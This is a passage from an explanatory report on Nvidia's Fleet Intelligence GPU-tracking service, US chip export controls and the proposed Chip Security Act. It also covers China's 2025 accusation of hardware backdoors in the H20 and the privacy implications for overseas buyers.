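The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. By then it could also check chips' signed reports against Nvidia's certificates, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generations after Hopper, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It could monitor Hopper chips, such as the H200, but without that check. Lambda, an American cloud company that had tried the service early, praised its alerts and the overview it gave of Lambda's chips.

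On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programmes that would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its chip-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia now described it as a tool for verifying the location and identity of products for US export compliance, and said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses signal delays and information from the servers to assess where chips are.

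For these customers, an optional program became compulsory in less than a year, before Congress had passed any law. Weinberg had predicted that websites and software makers would force a similar change by demanding the Pentium III's serial number. Nvidia, the supplier, imposed this requirement itself while under heavy pressure from Congress over smuggling.

Customers can see what the program collects because Nvidia published the source code, but the data goes to a service that Nvidia runs. CSET's researchers recommended that an independent organisation certified by Commerce operate any such system, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would be checking its own customers, and each discovery of smuggled chips might embarrass the company or cost it sales.

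Buyers may accept the software, even if they dislike the reasons for it, because it could help them get export licences. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia sales partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules put honest customers through another layer of checks and risked "vilifying an entire region". But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help customers get approval, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

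### China's accusation and its evidence

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

In its public notice, the regulator gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. Neither was evidence about the H20. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, and Nvidia could have had the technology without putting it in the H20. The notice included no test results and identified no flaw. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and published its broader rejection of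 kill switches the following week.

Chips of the H20's generation have identity keys, but a key that signs reports on request does not by itself let Nvidia find a chip or turn it off. Chinese engineers could not easily rule out hidden functions, just as their predecessors could not with the Pentium III in 1999. The regulator's suspicion was a reasonable motive for asking questions, but the regulator had not shown that the chip was unsafe.

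Chinese authorities' subsequent advice to buyers mixed security with industrial policy. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. A security concern would explain that emphasis, since secret data is most at risk there. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had reportedly concluded by then that Chinese chips could match what Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, which is a reason to buy Chinese chips whether or not Nvidia's are safe.

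Fear of American chips and a wish to help domestic manufacturers are hard to separate as motives, because either would lead a government to favour domestic chips. A government that wants to help its manufacturers also has every reason to publicise the fear. The best test would be how China treated an Nvidia chip that its experts had inspected and cleared, but no such case is publicly known.

In January 2026 the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Newsday reported that the chips first had to undergo a third-party review, that China could not use them for military purposes, and that Nvidia could sell China at most half as many as it sold to American customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran's 2026 analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models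 in the short term but did not seem to be changing China's drive to develop its own AI hardware and software. This suggests that China would have continued its industrial policy even without a dispute over tracking.

By July the Chip Security Act and its two companions were heading for the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the American restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This objection to trade policy covers much more than chip identities. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

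The Chip Security Act could make the tracking part of China's 2025 accusation true. Huizenga's version applies to covered chips exported to any foreign country, so a Chinese company that bought an H200 legally would also have to accept some form of checking. The Commerce Department might choose an audit instead of a signal from the chip, but Chinese officials could then cite a law, rather than a proposal by American lawmakers, when they warned buyers about tracking. They would still need evidence for the claim about remote shutdown.

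### Buyers in other countries

Huizenga's text directs Commerce to work out how the rules can apply in countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to store data domestically, and to be flexible where those laws call for a different approach. A signal check might conflict with such laws if the replies went to an American server along with customer details. An audit inside the country might avoid this problem, though some governments may object more to American inspectors than to American software.

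In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin, in order to curb smuggling. The permits give Malaysia a record of declared shipments without adding anything to the chips. The system depends on honest declarations and good customs work, and Malaysia might not share the information with Washington.

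Importing countries that accepted checks might get more chips, or get them sooner, because the act would require Commerce to consider recommending looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. That could matter a lot to a cloud company waiting for a licence. But CSIS asked in 2025 whether built-in controls would "preserve global trust" in American technology. The answer may depend on what alternatives buyers have. PC buyers in 1999 could switch to AMD, but Nvidia's customers have fewer options. Switching to AMD's AI chips would not avoid the requirements, because the act covers any chip in the listed categories exported under American rules.

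The privacy problem is also different from the one in 1999. A Pentium III was usually in one person's PC, while a data-centre chip may process work for thousands of people in a day, so the chip's identity reveals little about any of them. Huizenga's exemptions for central processors and products not intended for data centres keep home computers out of the scheme. Commerce would record each chip's "current end-user", a term that in export control normally means the company that receives the goods. If officials read it to include the people who rent computing time on the chip, the record would become much more personal.
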